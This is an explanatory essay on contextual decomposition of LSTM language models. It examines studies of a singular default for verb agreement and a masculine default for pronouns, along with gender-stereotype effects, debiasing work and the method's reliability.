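"Inside" has a different meaning in the INTERCEPT* column, where it covers the initial states and whatever the intercepts have already put into the cell. The words can still gate that stored content, but when they gate new content from an intercept, the product goes to γ (the second row from the bottom), which can distort the result.

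If the words contribute −2 to the input gate of the unit with a candidate intercept of 0.2 and an input intercept of 0, the gate closes to 0.119 and only about 0.02 of new content enters the cell. INTERCEPT* still puts 0.5 × 0.197, or about 0.10, into β, and γ receives −0.08 to make up the difference. If the words contribute 2 instead, about 0.17 enters the cell and β still receives 0.10. INTERCEPT* can therefore overstate or understate the effect of the intercepts, depending on how the words change the gate. A preference found this way also can't be attributed to the intercepts alone, because β includes the initial states too.

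¬INTERCEPT has a more serious drawback. In the cell example it keeps only the phrase's and the context's shares of the forget gate, (0.368 − 0.164) × 0.5 = 0.102. It leaves out not just content that comes from an intercept but also the intercept's help in remembering content from the subject. Over several words the effect compounds. If the forget gate received the same three inputs at each of four steps and nothing new entered the cell, the parts would develop like this:

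| Interaction set | β after one step | γ after one step | β after four steps | γ after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CD | 0.523 | 0.006 | 0.597 | −0.236 |
| IN | 0.440 | 0.088 | 0.301 | 0.060 |
| ¬INTERCEPT | 0.102 | 0.427 | 0.001 | 0.360 |
| Whole cell | 0.528 | | 0.361 | |

Under ¬INTERCEPT, almost nothing of the subject remains after four words, although the real cell retains 60% of it. The set therefore doesn't show how the network would behave without its default but with its memory intact. Original CD errs in the opposite direction and attributes more to the phrase than the whole cell contains.

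Much of this comes from the constant 0.5. If the analyst gave it to the context instead of the intercept, β after one step would be 0.273 under original CD and 0.352 under ¬INTERCEPT. IN would stay at 0.440, because it uses the whole forget gate. The order of adding inputs also matters. Putting the intercept first lowers the ¬INTERCEPT figure from 0.102 to 0.075 but does not change IN at this gate. Jumelet and colleagues also found in their experiments that changing the order affected ¬INTERCEPT most.

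### Splitting the products evenly

An analyst can also avoid choosing an interaction set. By default, diagNNose's later code applies the Shapley average to products as well as gates, so a product of two terms is split equally between their sources. In the cell example, the phrase receives all of its product with itself and half of every other product it takes part in, for a total of 0.331.

Splitting the product equally is also a decision about credit, though it looks more neutral than IN. When *boys* opens a gate for content from *car*, it gives *boys* half of the product, which the content rule was meant to prevent. Arras and colleagues considered equal splitting as one alternative in 2019, and it did little better than chance at identifying the influential words in movie reviews.

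The same disagreement has carried over to transformers, where attention multiplies content from each word by a weight. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that some methods treat the weights as constants and give all the credit to the content, while a newer variant of LRP called AttnLRP gives half to the weights.

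## Testing what a verb's number depends on

Jumelet and colleagues used these interaction sets to find out why the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues chooses *greet* or *greets* after a phrase like *The boys near the car*. They first computed how much each word contributes to the two verb forms. Then they pruned the prediction by keeping only the contribution of one source, such as the subject or the intercepts, and counted how often the model still preferred the correct verb.

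### The sentences

Lakretz and colleagues generated the sentences from templates. The most important template is *the*, a noun, a preposition, *the*, another noun and a verb. They filled it from small pools of words (20 nouns for subjects and objects, 5 prepositions, 10 nouns for locations and 15 verbs), which they chose so that no combination would sound odd. Any of the subjects could plausibly do what any of the verbs describes, which removes the shortcut in *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*.

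Each sentence comes in four versions, labelled by the number of the subject and then of the second noun. SP, for example, has a singular subject and a plural attractor. Crossing the two numbers separates strategies that a single score would mix up. This is the accuracy that some simple strategies would get:

| Strategy | SS: *boy near the car* | SP: *boy near the cars* | PS: *boys near the car* | PP: *boys near the cars* |
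|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the subject | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agree with the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always singular | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always plural | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Jumelet and colleagues used two other templates. One has nothing between the subject and verb (*The boy greets the guy*), and the other has a phrase containing a proper name between them (*The boys near Pat greet the guy*).

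Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each condition, but in the simple template these contain at most 300 different problems (20 subjects × 15 verbs), because the network reads the object too late for it to affect the prediction. Each verb also accounts for about 7% of a score, so a gap of a few points between two conditions could come from a single verb.

Readers can repeat the test with Jumelet's diagNNose library, which supports these sentences and includes code for scoring a model on them and computing the contributions.

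### Reading the contribution matrix

To compute the contributions, the analyst puts each word in focus in turn, follows its inside part through the network, and divides the result by the full logit of the word being predicted:

$$
\text{contribution to word } k = \frac{\beta^z_k}{z_k}
$$

The results form a matrix with one row for each input word, an extra row for the initial states, and one column for each word whose prediction the analyst wants to explain. Each column shows how much each row contributed to that word's logit. The last two columns are the ones that matter here because they represent the correct and incorrect forms of the verb.

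Jumelet and colleagues averaged these matrices separately over the SP and PS sentences. The plural subject makes the largest contribution to the correct verb in the PS sentences, but the singular subject contributes surprisingly little in the SP sentences, where much of the verb's logit comes from other sources.

The columns for the incorrect verb show the same pattern. An incorrect plural verb gets its contributions mostly from a plural noun, which in an SP sentence is the attractor. An incorrect singular verb also gets strong contributions from words without number, such as *the* and *near*. The plural therefore seems to need a plural noun, while almost any word can support the singular, and this was Jumelet and colleagues' first evidence that the singular is the default.

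The percentages can mislead, though, because each is a share of one verb's logit, while the choice between two verbs depends on the difference between their logits. Suppose *greets* has a logit of 10 and *greet* a logit of 6, and the subject contributes 2 to the first and 1.5 to the second. The subject favours *greets* by 0.5, but it contributes 20% of the logit for *greets* and 25% of the logit for *greet*, so a reader who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that it favours the plural.

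The percentages also depend on the logits' zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but in this example it would turn the 20% and 25% into 10% and 9.4%, reversing their order. Subtracting one raw contribution from the other avoids both problems, so that difference is the better number to report for a choice between two verb forms.

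A column doesn't have to add up to 100% either, although Jumelet and colleagues call it the complete decomposition of a word. The decoder intercept is part of the full logit but belongs to no word. Besides, each word has its own pass, in which all the other words form one group, and shares depend on the grouping. If three words each contribute 1 to a tanh, the output is $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. Putting one word in focus against the other two gives it a share of

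$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1) + \tanh(3) - \tanh(2)\big) = 0.396
$$

and three such shares add up to 1.189, about a fifth too much.

The matrix is therefore a good way to spot an asymmetry, but a poor way to measure it.

### Pruning the prediction

Pruning compares the two verb forms directly, so it avoids the problem with percentages. The analyst computes $D\beta^h_T + b_d$, which is the inside part of the logits plus the decoder intercept, and checks which form scores higher. Keeping only the subject's contribution should raise accuracy if the network relies on the subject, because the attractor can no longer interfere, but should not raise it if the network relies on other cues in the sentence.

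These are the accuracies in percent, with shares averaged over all orders of adding the inputs. "Subject alone" is the interaction set IN with the subject in focus, and ¬INTERCEPT also has the subject in focus:

| Sentence | Condition | Full model | Subject alone | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | S | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple | P | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
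| Noun phrase | SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Noun phrase | SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Noun phrase | PS | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Noun phrase | PP | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| Name | SS | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| Name | PS | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The fourth column doesn't fully isolate the subject, because under IN, the other words still gate the subject's content. Pruning removes only the content that those words contribute.

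For plural subjects, accuracy rises to 100% on both kinds of noun-phrase sentence, and from 68.9% to 98.3% on sentences with a name. When the full model gets *The boys near Pat greet* wrong, it has usually kept the plural from *boys*, but something else outweighs it. That could be the default, or it could be *Pat*, since a name takes a singular verb and may be an unusually strong singular attractor. This second possibility weakens the name sentences as evidence for a default.

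For singular subjects, by contrast, accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.0% on SS sentences, which contain nothing misleading to remove. It falls further on the simple sentences, from 100% to 73.3%, although the only word before the subject is *the*. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model bases some of its singular predictions on information outside the subject.

### Why 99.8% is not a good score

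INTERCEPT* scores 99.8% on SS sentences and 98.8% on SP sentences, better than the full model on both, but 0% on PS and 7.0% on PP. Its average over the four conditions is 51.4%, about chance. These scores almost exactly match the "always singular" row in the table of strategies, because INTERCEPT* chooses the singular in 99.8%, 98.8%, 100% and 93.0% of SS, SP, PS and PP sentences, respectively.

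With the content of every word removed, the model still predicts singular verbs but almost stops predicting plural ones. This is what one would expect from a singular default, and it is the experiment's strongest evidence for one.

Still, INTERCEPT* doesn't measure only the model's constants. In the simple sentences, it yields the singular 97.3% of the time after a singular subject and 67.3% of the time after a plural one, so some information about the subject affects the result, presumably through the gates. The inside part also includes the initial states. These have their own row in the contribution matrix, but the accuracies don't separate their effect from that of the intercepts.

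¬INTERCEPT instead favors plural verbs. It gets nearly every plural subject right, but only 60.5% to 76.2% of the singular ones. Jumelet and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for plural verbs, which seems overstated. Across the four noun-phrase conditions, ¬INTERCEPT chooses the plural 67% of the time, when 50% would be correct, and it still chooses the singular more often than not after a singular subject. Their description much better fits the figures they got by always putting the intercept first.

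### Removing the decoder intercept

The accuracies so far include the decoder intercept, which is higher on average for plural verbs. Leaving it in is awkward because pruning removes the singular preference in the rest of the network, which normally counteracts the plural preference in the output layer.

Jumelet and colleagues also give the accuracies without it:

| Sentence | Condition | Subject alone | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
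|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | S | 91.3 | 100 | 86.3 |
| Simple | P | 100 | 7.7 | 100 |
| Noun phrase | SS | 99.7 | 99.8 | 88.7 |
| Noun phrase | SP | 99.3 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Noun phrase | PS | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Noun phrase | PP | 99.3 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Name | SS | 91.3 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Name | PS | 98.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

INTERCEPT*'s predictions are now even closer to constant. Its accuracy on simple sentences with a plural subject drops from 32.7% to 7.7%, so the decoder intercept was responsible for most of the plural verbs it had predicted correctly there. The singular default must therefore come from the gate intercepts or the initial states.

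The column for the subject alone changes more than Jumelet and colleagues' discussion suggests. In noun-phrase sentences, the difference between singular and plural subjects has almost disappeared: singular subjects score 99.7% and 99.3%, and plural subjects score 100% and 99.3%. The earlier drop to 93.0% on SS sentences came mostly from a plural preference that nothing was left to offset, though it had seemed to show that the singular subject provided too little information. Some of the difference remains in simple sentences, where singular subjects score 91.3% and plural subjects score 100%.

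IN counts some products that involve intercepts as part of the subject's contribution, so the built-in singular preference may partly raise these scores. ¬INTERCEPT leaves out the decoder intercept, so no constant contributes directly to its prediction, yet it still gets 83.5% to 90.9% of the singular subjects right. If singular nouns carried no information about number, it's hard to see why it would do so well on them while also getting practically every plural subject right.

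Singular nouns provide evidence for singular verbs, though less reliably than plural nouns do for plural verbs. The network seems to use both a singular default and some positive evidence for the singular. This also fits the unit that Lakretz and colleagues found to matter only for singular subjects better than a default alone would.

Removing a plural preference should raise the scores for singular subjects, and in the table it almost always does, but for SS sentences with a name, the subject-alone score falls from 97.7% to 91.3%. The decoder intercept is higher for plural verbs only on average, so a few verbs could have a higher intercept in the singular. But the noun-phrase sentences use the same pool of verbs and show no such fall. The two figures would fit the pattern if they were swapped, so this may be a misprint.

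### A second LSTM

Jumelet and colleagues also ran their experiments on the much larger language model from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016). They report similar results but give no numbers. Jozefowicz and colleagues trained their model on about 800 million words, roughly ten times as many as the smaller model, with a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words instead of 50,000. Similar results from such different models make it less likely that the default is an accident of one training run or one sample of Wikipedia.

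Jozefowicz and colleagues also set the forget gates' intercepts to 1 before training, which on its own holds the gates 73% open at the start. Some of what a decomposition attributes to the intercepts in that model may therefore result from this choice. An open forget gate preserves any tendency toward the singular or plural already in the cell, but it does not create a tendency toward the singular.

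### The more common form is not the default

The LSTM's default for these verbs is singular, even though the plural forms were more than five times as common in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues called it surprising that the model's weights encode a default for the rarer class.

The imbalance isn't peculiar to Wikipedia. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, counted 15 verbs, including *greet*, in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The forms without *-s* are about twelve times as common overall. The ratio varies a lot from verb to verb:

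| Verb | With *-s* | Without *-s* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stimulate* | 705,576 | 1,522,151 | 2.2 |
| *greet* | 141,839 | 1,886,071 | 13.3 |
| *know* | 11,077,961 | 130,967,397 | 11.8 |
| *understand* | 1,385,876 | 30,822,538 | 22.2 |

The most likely explanation is that these counts include the other uses of *greet* that Lakretz and colleagues pointed out. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) notes that "plural" is only a convenient label for this form. A simple word count would include *to greet*, *will greet* and *did not greet* as plurals, although none of them requires a plural subject. Jumelet and colleagues do not say that they separated these uses.

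Suppose the training text contains 100 cases of *greets* and 500 of *greet*. If 68% of third-person subjects are singular, as in Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus, about 47 of the cases of *greet* should have third-person plural subjects (100 × 32/68). The other 453, or roughly 90%, would have to be infinitives or follow *I* or *you*. That share is high but not absurd, since this verb form is also used after *to*, *will*, *can* and *did*.

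The weak point is the 68%, which covers all verbs, including very common ones like *is*. The proportion depends heavily on which sentences are selected. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested a model on 23,298 sentences from the same Wikipedia collection, and 70% of the verbs in their selection were plural. To get the relevant proportion, someone would have to count third-person subjects for these 15 verbs in the LSTM's own training text. A program that labels each word's part of speech and distinguishes infinitives from present-tense verbs could do most of the counting.

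Raw frequency does affect other networks. Wei and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. On nonsense sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its competitor, and 62.5% of the time when the competitor was at least 16 times as common. To test whether frequency was the cause, they removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back controlled numbers of them, and retrained BERT. With the correct form's frequency held fixed, BERT made more errors when the competitor was more common.

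By that standard, the LSTM should fall back on *greet*. Small transformers do this early in their training. Michaelov and Arnett tested copies of the Pythia models saved at many points during training. At first, the models nearly always preferred *is* to *are*, but for the other verbs they preferred the form without *-s*. In both cases, that is the more common word. Next they began to match the verb's number to the nearest noun, and later they improved on all kinds of sentences. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that such models learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs of words, then of longer sequences.

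The LSTM may have learned both kinds of frequency and stored them in different places. The decoder intercept is the same at every position in every sentence, so it is a natural place for the overall frequency of a word, and it does favour the plural forms. If it matched a ratio of five to one exactly, *greet* would start with a lead of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ over *greets*. But after a noun phrase whose number is unknown, a good prediction would be closer to 68% singular, which is a lead of $\ln(68/32) = 0.75$ for *greets*. The rest of the network would have to supply the difference:

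$$
1.61 + 0.75 = 2.36
$$

On this account, part of the singular default corrects for the output layer's bias toward the more common form. The numbers are only illustrative, since Jumelet and colleagues don't report the decoder intercepts of individual verbs.

Gate intercepts are also present at every position, so if they favour *greets* after *The boys near the car*, they may still favour it after *The boys near the car will*. Only *greet* is possible there, and *will* would have to overcome their effect. Computing INTERCEPT* for sentences with *will* would be a simple test. If the singular preference disappeared, it would be a default for verbs that follow a subject, and the frequency of infinitives would no longer be puzzling. If it remained, the network would have a general preference for the rarer word, which the frequency of singular subjects could not easily explain.

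## Testing what a pronoun's gender depends on

Accuracy does not show how a model chooses a pronoun, since both *he* and *she* make sense after *The father likes the woman, because*. A prediction of *she* may depend on *the woman* or on something else, so Jumelet and colleagues used the decomposition to find out which noun it depended on.

A simpler approach is to assume that *he* refers to the man and *she* to the woman. *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) compares the probabilities of the two pronouns to find out which person a model links to the explanation. A masculine default would distort this test, because the model would seem to prefer whichever person is male. The study uses 200 versions of each sentence, with different names and both orders of the genders, which should average out any default. Jumelet and colleagues wanted to measure the default instead.

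### The two sets of sentences

Their templates come from WinoBias, a test for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built it from sentences that mention two people by their jobs. In one of its two patterns, one person does something to another, followed by a conjunction, a pronoun and circumstances that show which person the pronoun refers to. A language model has to predict the pronoun before it reaches those circumstances, so the preceding words don't determine which person it refers to.

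WinoBias sorts 40 jobs into two lists by whether women hold more or less than half of the positions in US labour statistics. Women's share ranges from 2% for carpenters to 95% for secretaries. It averages 25% in the "male" jobs and 76% in the "female" ones, so the two lists are about equally skewed. Each list also includes a few jobs near the middle, such as salesperson (48%) and editor (52%).

Jumelet and colleagues made one set of sentences with these jobs and another with nouns whose gender is unambiguous, such as *king*, *bride* and *father*. Each set has four conditions, labelled by the gender of the subject and then of the object, with 500 sentences per condition. *The father likes the woman, because* is an MF sentence. This is how often the full model gives *he* a higher score than *she*, in percent:

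| Condition | Unambiguous nouns | Stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| MM | 100 | 100 |
| MF | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| FM | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| FF | 1.2 | 84.6 |

When a sentence contains a man and a woman, both referred to by unambiguous nouns, the full model picks *he* 47.8% of the time, averaged over the two orders. It therefore has no overall preference for *he*. It slightly favours the pronoun that matches the subject, picking *he* in 58.6% of sentences with a male subject and *she* in 63.0% of those with a female subject.

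The verbs may partly explain that lean. *John praised Mary because* makes most readers expect something about Mary, while other verbs make them expect something about the subject. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020) reports that such verbs affect which person a model's pronoun refers to. But a verb that favours the subject does so whether the subject is male or female, so its effect should largely cancel out in the 47.8%.

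The results are very different for stereotyped jobs, where *he* is more likely than *she* in 92% of all sentences. Even when a sentence contains two stereotypically "female" jobs, *she* is more likely only 15.4% of the time.

### One noun at a time

Jumelet and colleagues first compared each noun's contribution to the two pronouns:

$$
\frac{\beta^z_{\textit{he}}}{z_{\textit{he}}} - \frac{\beta^z_{\textit{she}}}{z_{\textit{she}}}
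$$

A positive result means that the noun contributes a larger part of the logit for *he* than of the logit for *she*. Comparing percentages of two different logits is as risky here as it was for verbs, but the pattern is clear. Results are positive for unambiguously male nouns and negative for female nouns, with the female nouns further from zero. So the model draws on the noun of the matching gender when it predicts a pronoun.

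They then pruned the prediction, as they had done for verbs. The table gives the percentage of sentences with unambiguous nouns in which *he* wins. The first number in each cell includes the decoder intercept and the second leaves it out:

| Condition | Subject alone | Object alone | INTERCEPT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 100 / 93.2 | 100 / 97.8 | 100 / 93.2 |
| MF | 100 / 86.4 | 47.2 / 0.8 | 100 / 96.0 |
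| FM | 29.2 / 0.6 | 100 / 97.2 | 100 / 98.0 |
| FF | 77.2 / 0.8 | 88.8 / 1.2 | 100 / 92.2 |

The oddest figure is the 77.2% for subjects in FF sentences, where the model usually appears to predict *he* from a word like *bride*. The masculine result comes from the decoder intercept, a constant in the output layer. Without it, the figure drops to 0.8%, so the noun itself nearly always favours *she*.

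The two numbers also show roughly how strong the noun's effect is. The decoder intercept is 1.66 higher for *he* (7.75) than for *she* (6.09). The subject favours *she* by less than 1.66 in 76.4% of the FF sentences (77.2 − 0.8) and by more in 22.8%.

Female subjects do much better when the object is male. In FM sentences, 70.8% of them favour *she* by more than 1.66. It may seem strange that a woman counts for more next to a man, but this is probably an effect of dividing the credit. Suppose two nouns each contribute 1 to a tanh. The output is 0.964, so each receives 0.482. If one contributes 1 and the other −1, the first receives

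$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1) - \tanh(0) + \tanh(0) - \tanh(-1)\big) = 0.762
$$

The effect of the two female nouns is already close to its maximum and is divided between them, so each noun's share may be too small to overcome the decoder intercept alone. Together they overcome it easily, and the full model predicts *she* in 98.8% of these sentences. The 77.2% figure therefore shouldn't be used to predict what the model would do with only one woman in the sentence.

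The figure also depends on the order in which the analyst adds the inputs. If the analyst always adds the intercepts first, subjects alone yield *he* in 50.0% of the FF sentences instead of 77.2%, and in 6.2% of the FM sentences instead of 29.2%. Jumelet and colleagues say that the pattern stays the same, but only its direction does.

INTERCEPT* keeps the contributions of the gate intercepts and the initial states. With the decoder intercept included, *he* scores higher in every sentence, which isn't very informative because that intercept alone favours *he* by 1.66. Without the decoder intercept, *he* still scores higher in 92.2% to 98.0% of the sentences, and the variation doesn't follow the gender of the nouns. The masculine default therefore has at least two sources, the decoder intercept and some mixture of the gate intercepts and the initial states.

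### A head start for *he*

In the ratio of the two probabilities, the difference between the decoder intercepts becomes a constant factor:

$$
\frac{p(\textit{he})}{p(\textit{she})} = e^{\,7.75 - 6.09} \times e^{\,(Dh)_{\textit{he}} - (Dh)_{\textit{she}}} \approx 5.3 \times e^{\,(Dh)_{\textit{he}} - (Dh)_{\textit{she}}}
$$

If the rest of the network favoured neither pronoun, the intercept of 1.66 would make *he* 5.3 times as likely as *she*. In the training text, *he* is nearly four times as common, which would correspond to an intercept of about 1.39. The two values are close enough to suggest that the intercept mostly reflects how common the two words are.

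Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, explain why this would make sense. The formula combines a prediction that depends on the context with one that doesn't, and the best prediction without context is each word's frequency. Training doesn't always separate the two in this way, though. In their own translation models, which are transformers, the output intercept hardly moved from its initial values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2, a transformer with no such intercept, a constant one step earlier similarly makes common words more likely.

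For both verbs and pronouns, then, the LSTM's decoder intercept favours the more common word. The difference lies in the rest of the network:

| | Decoder intercept favours | INTERCEPT* without it favours | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | plural | singular | singular |
| Pronouns | *he* | *he* | *he* |

With verbs, the two effects work against each other and the singular wins. With pronouns they add up.

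The decoder intercept already more than covers the difference in frequency between *he* and *she*. One possible reason for the network's second push towards *he* is that *she* usually follows some mention of a woman. Suppose a text contains 80 cases of *he* and 20 of *she*, and that 15 of the 20 come after a feminine noun or name while none of the 80 do. In all other contexts, *he* outnumbers *she* 80 to 5, or 16 to 1. A good prediction there requires a difference of $\ln 16 = 2.77$, but the decoder intercept supplies only 1.66. These counts are invented, but they show that a well-trained model's default can be stronger than the overall frequencies suggest.

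Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default isn't directly tied to frequency, because the masculine default, *he*, is the more common pronoun, while the singular default is the rarer verb form. They add that a firm answer would require more models. But if plural verb forms are more common only because the count includes infinitives and similar uses, then both defaults are the more common category once those uses are excluded.

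### Do only male stereotypes count?

Jumelet and colleagues also conclude that the model treats stereotypically male jobs as male but doesn't treat stereotypically female jobs as female. In their comparison of contributions, "male" jobs favour *he* even more than words like *father* do, and "female" jobs don't favour *she*. These are the pruned results for the jobs, again with the decoder intercept and then without it:

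| Condition | Subject alone | Object alone | INTERCEPT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88.0 |
| MF | 100 / 99.6 | 95.4 / 84.0 | 100 / 84.8 |
| FM | 90.6 / 77.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 91.0 |
| FF | 92.8 / 75.6 | 97.4 / 84.0 | 100 / 89.2 |

The second half of their conclusion fits the table fairly well. Even without the decoder intercept, a "female" job favours *he* about 75% to 84% of the time, whereas an unambiguously female noun almost never does. Still, "female" jobs favour *he* less often than "male" ones, which practically always do. In the full model, replacing two "male" jobs with two "female" ones raises the share of *she* from 0% to 15.4%.

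The first half is harder to confirm because the experiment has no neutral nouns, such as *person* or *neighbour*. Suppose a neutral noun favoured *he* by 1, a "male" job by 2 and a "female" job by 0. The two stereotypes would be equally strong, but only the male one would appear to matter. This could well happen here, since under the interaction set IN a noun's contribution includes some products that involve intercepts, and the intercepts favour *he*. ¬INTERCEPT would leave those products out, but Jumelet and colleagues report it only for verbs.

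Job titles may also suggest a man regardless of the job. In OntoNotes, a collection of texts for training coreference programs, Zhao and colleagues found that more than 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns are male, and that mentions of men are over twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women. Together, these figures give odds of roughly 8 to 1 that a person with a job title is a man. If Wikipedia is similar, *the editor* is evidence for *he* even without any stereotype about editors. This might also be why "male" jobs favour *he* more reliably than *father* or *king*, which often appear in texts about a daughter or a queen.

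Later work makes it less likely that the network fails to learn female stereotypes. For *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues trained new LSTMs of nearly the same design on the same Wikipedia text. These models' vectors for jobs lean more towards female than male, and those for *nurse* and *receptionist* are strongly female. The 2019 model may have learned similar associations that are too weak to overcome its default. Some may also be based on very little text, since *receptionist* occurs only 66 times in the training data, compared with 783 for *nurse*.

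The table thus supports only the narrower conclusion that stereotypically female jobs rarely provide enough evidence to overcome the masculine default. It remains unclear whether male stereotypes provide evidence of their own or merely leave the default in place.

### Removing the bias

Jumelet and colleagues suggested that their findings could help researchers detect and remove bias, and might clarify a problem that Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raised in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Many methods try to remove gender from word vectors by deleting the direction that separates *he* from *she*. Gonen and Goldberg found that this mostly hides the bias. In two sets of vectors treated this way, a classifier could still distinguish words that had leaned male from words that had leaned female, with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy.

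The leftover bias they found is in the similarities between words, while the decomposition places the LSTM's default partly in constants that changing the word vectors would not affect. Cleaning the vectors could even make pronoun predictions worse. If the nouns no longer carried any gender, the model would lose its evidence for *she* but keep its default, so it might predict *he* nearly everywhere.

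Van der Wal and colleagues came closest to following up the suggestion. They repeatedly removed the direction that best separates masculine from feminine words, and three rounds greatly reduced the bias with little damage to the model's predictions. The first round reduced the female bias of the job vectors but increased the male bias. They had found that a single unit in the vectors mainly marks feminine words, while information about masculine words is spread over many units, and they connected this with the masculine default reported in 2019. However, they measured the model's bias by how similar it makes sentences about a job to sentences about a man or a woman, which doesn't show how the removal affected *he* and *she*.

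De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did change the pronouns, in the same LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied. They searched for the smallest set of hidden units that could reverse the model's choice in sentences like *The economist [verb] because*. Changing about 6 of the 1,300 units at the job title reversed the choice in 95.8% of cases. The choice is therefore easy to control, but this intervention reverses the model's preference rather than removing it.

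None of these studies used contextual decomposition to remove bias, and later work on transformers has mostly relied on interventions too. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, including Zuidema, replaced parts of GPT-2's internal activity to find the components behind its stereotyped pronouns, then retrained only those components. GPT-2's preference for stereotyped sentences fell at best from 58% to 55% on one test and barely changed on WinoBias. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes finding the responsible components by intervention and then changing them as the standard approach to gender bias.

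*Dual Debiasing* (2025) draws a distinction similar to the one between *father* and *doctor*, aiming to remove stereotypes while keeping gender that a word really expresses. In the layers it edits, the method removes at least 99% of the measured link to stereotypes, but also 57% to 69% of the link to factual gender.

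## Checking whether the decomposition can be trusted

The findings that singular and masculine are the defaults both depend on how contextual decomposition divides the network's output between the words and the intercepts. The parts may not add up to the actual output, or they may add up even though the method attributes some of the output to the wrong source.

The first problem is negligible. In *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found that the sum of the two parts differed from their LSTM's actual logits by less than 0.001% on average, which rounding could explain. But they warn in a footnote that this figure doesn't cover errors in how the method divides credit between the parts. For instance, replacing words outside the phrase in focus might change the phrase's own part, although most of the effect should appear in the other part.

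### Interactions between words

Saphra and Lopez turned the method's dependence on grouping into a measurement. They run the decomposition with word A in focus, with word B in focus, and with both. If the two separate contributions add up to the joint one, the words act independently. The size of the mismatch is their "decompositional interdependence":

$$
DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}
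$$

Here $h_A$ is the inside part of the hidden state when A is in focus, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. In English sentences, the interdependence of two words generally fell as their grammatical distance grew, even among pairs the same number of words apart. That's encouraging, because we wouldn't expect an arbitrary division of credit to follow the grammar.

The measure also picks up effects unrelated to grammar. In the earlier example of three words that each contribute 1 to a tanh, any two of them have a joint share of 0.599 but separate shares of 0.396 each, which gives an interdependence of 0.32. The words have no special relation, and the interdependence arises only because the tanh curve flattens.

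Saphra and Lopez then studied how an LSTM learns pairs like *either* and *or*. In their artificial language, an opening symbol is always followed by a closing symbol a fixed number of words later, with a filler phrase in between. In one version of the training text, the fillers also appear often elsewhere, so the network can memorise them. In the other, they appear only between the two symbols.

Saphra and Lopez conclude that a network trained with familiar fillers learns early to link the opening symbol to the closing one, but in a way that depends on those fillers. When the filler is new, the network fails to predict the closing symbol, as if it had not learned the rule. Yet with only the opening symbol in focus, the inside part of the decomposition favours the closing symbol, and it starts to do so earlier in training than in the network trained with unfamiliar fillers. Interdependence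 between the opening symbol and the filler is also higher.

This is an interesting use of the method, but it can't also test the method. The network's output and the decomposition disagree, and the conclusion relies on the decomposition. If the decomposition assigns credit incorrectly, the conclusion may be wrong too. The same applies to the pruned predictions of verbs and pronouns.

### Putting the intercept first

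Jumelet and colleagues ran their experiments with all orders of adding the inputs, and also with only the orders that begin with the intercept. There are reasonable arguments for both rules, so a conclusion that holds under only one of them is hard to trust.

The singular default passes this check. INTERCEPT\*, which keeps the contributions of the intercepts and the initial states, yields the singular in nearly every noun-phrase sentence under both rules. With the intercept first, the rate is at least 99.5% in all four conditions.

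The results for ¬INTERCEPT, which leaves out every product that involves a gate intercept, change a lot. With the intercept first, accuracy on noun-phrase sentences with a singular subject is 14.8% when the second noun is singular and 14.3% when it is plural. Over all orders, it is 72.7% and 60.5%. The difference is easier to interpret if one converts the accuracies into how often ¬INTERCEPT chooses the plural verb, in percent:

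| Sentence | Subject and second noun | Intercept first | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | S | 92.3 | 30.3 |
| Simple | P | 65.7 | 100 |
| Noun phrase | SS | 85.2 | 27.3 |
| Noun phrase | SP | 85.7 | 39.5 |
| Noun phrase | PS | 82.7 | 100 |
| Noun phrase | PP | 81.0 | 99.8 |
| Name | SS | 87.6 | 23.8 |
| Name | PS | 82.0 | 99.9 |

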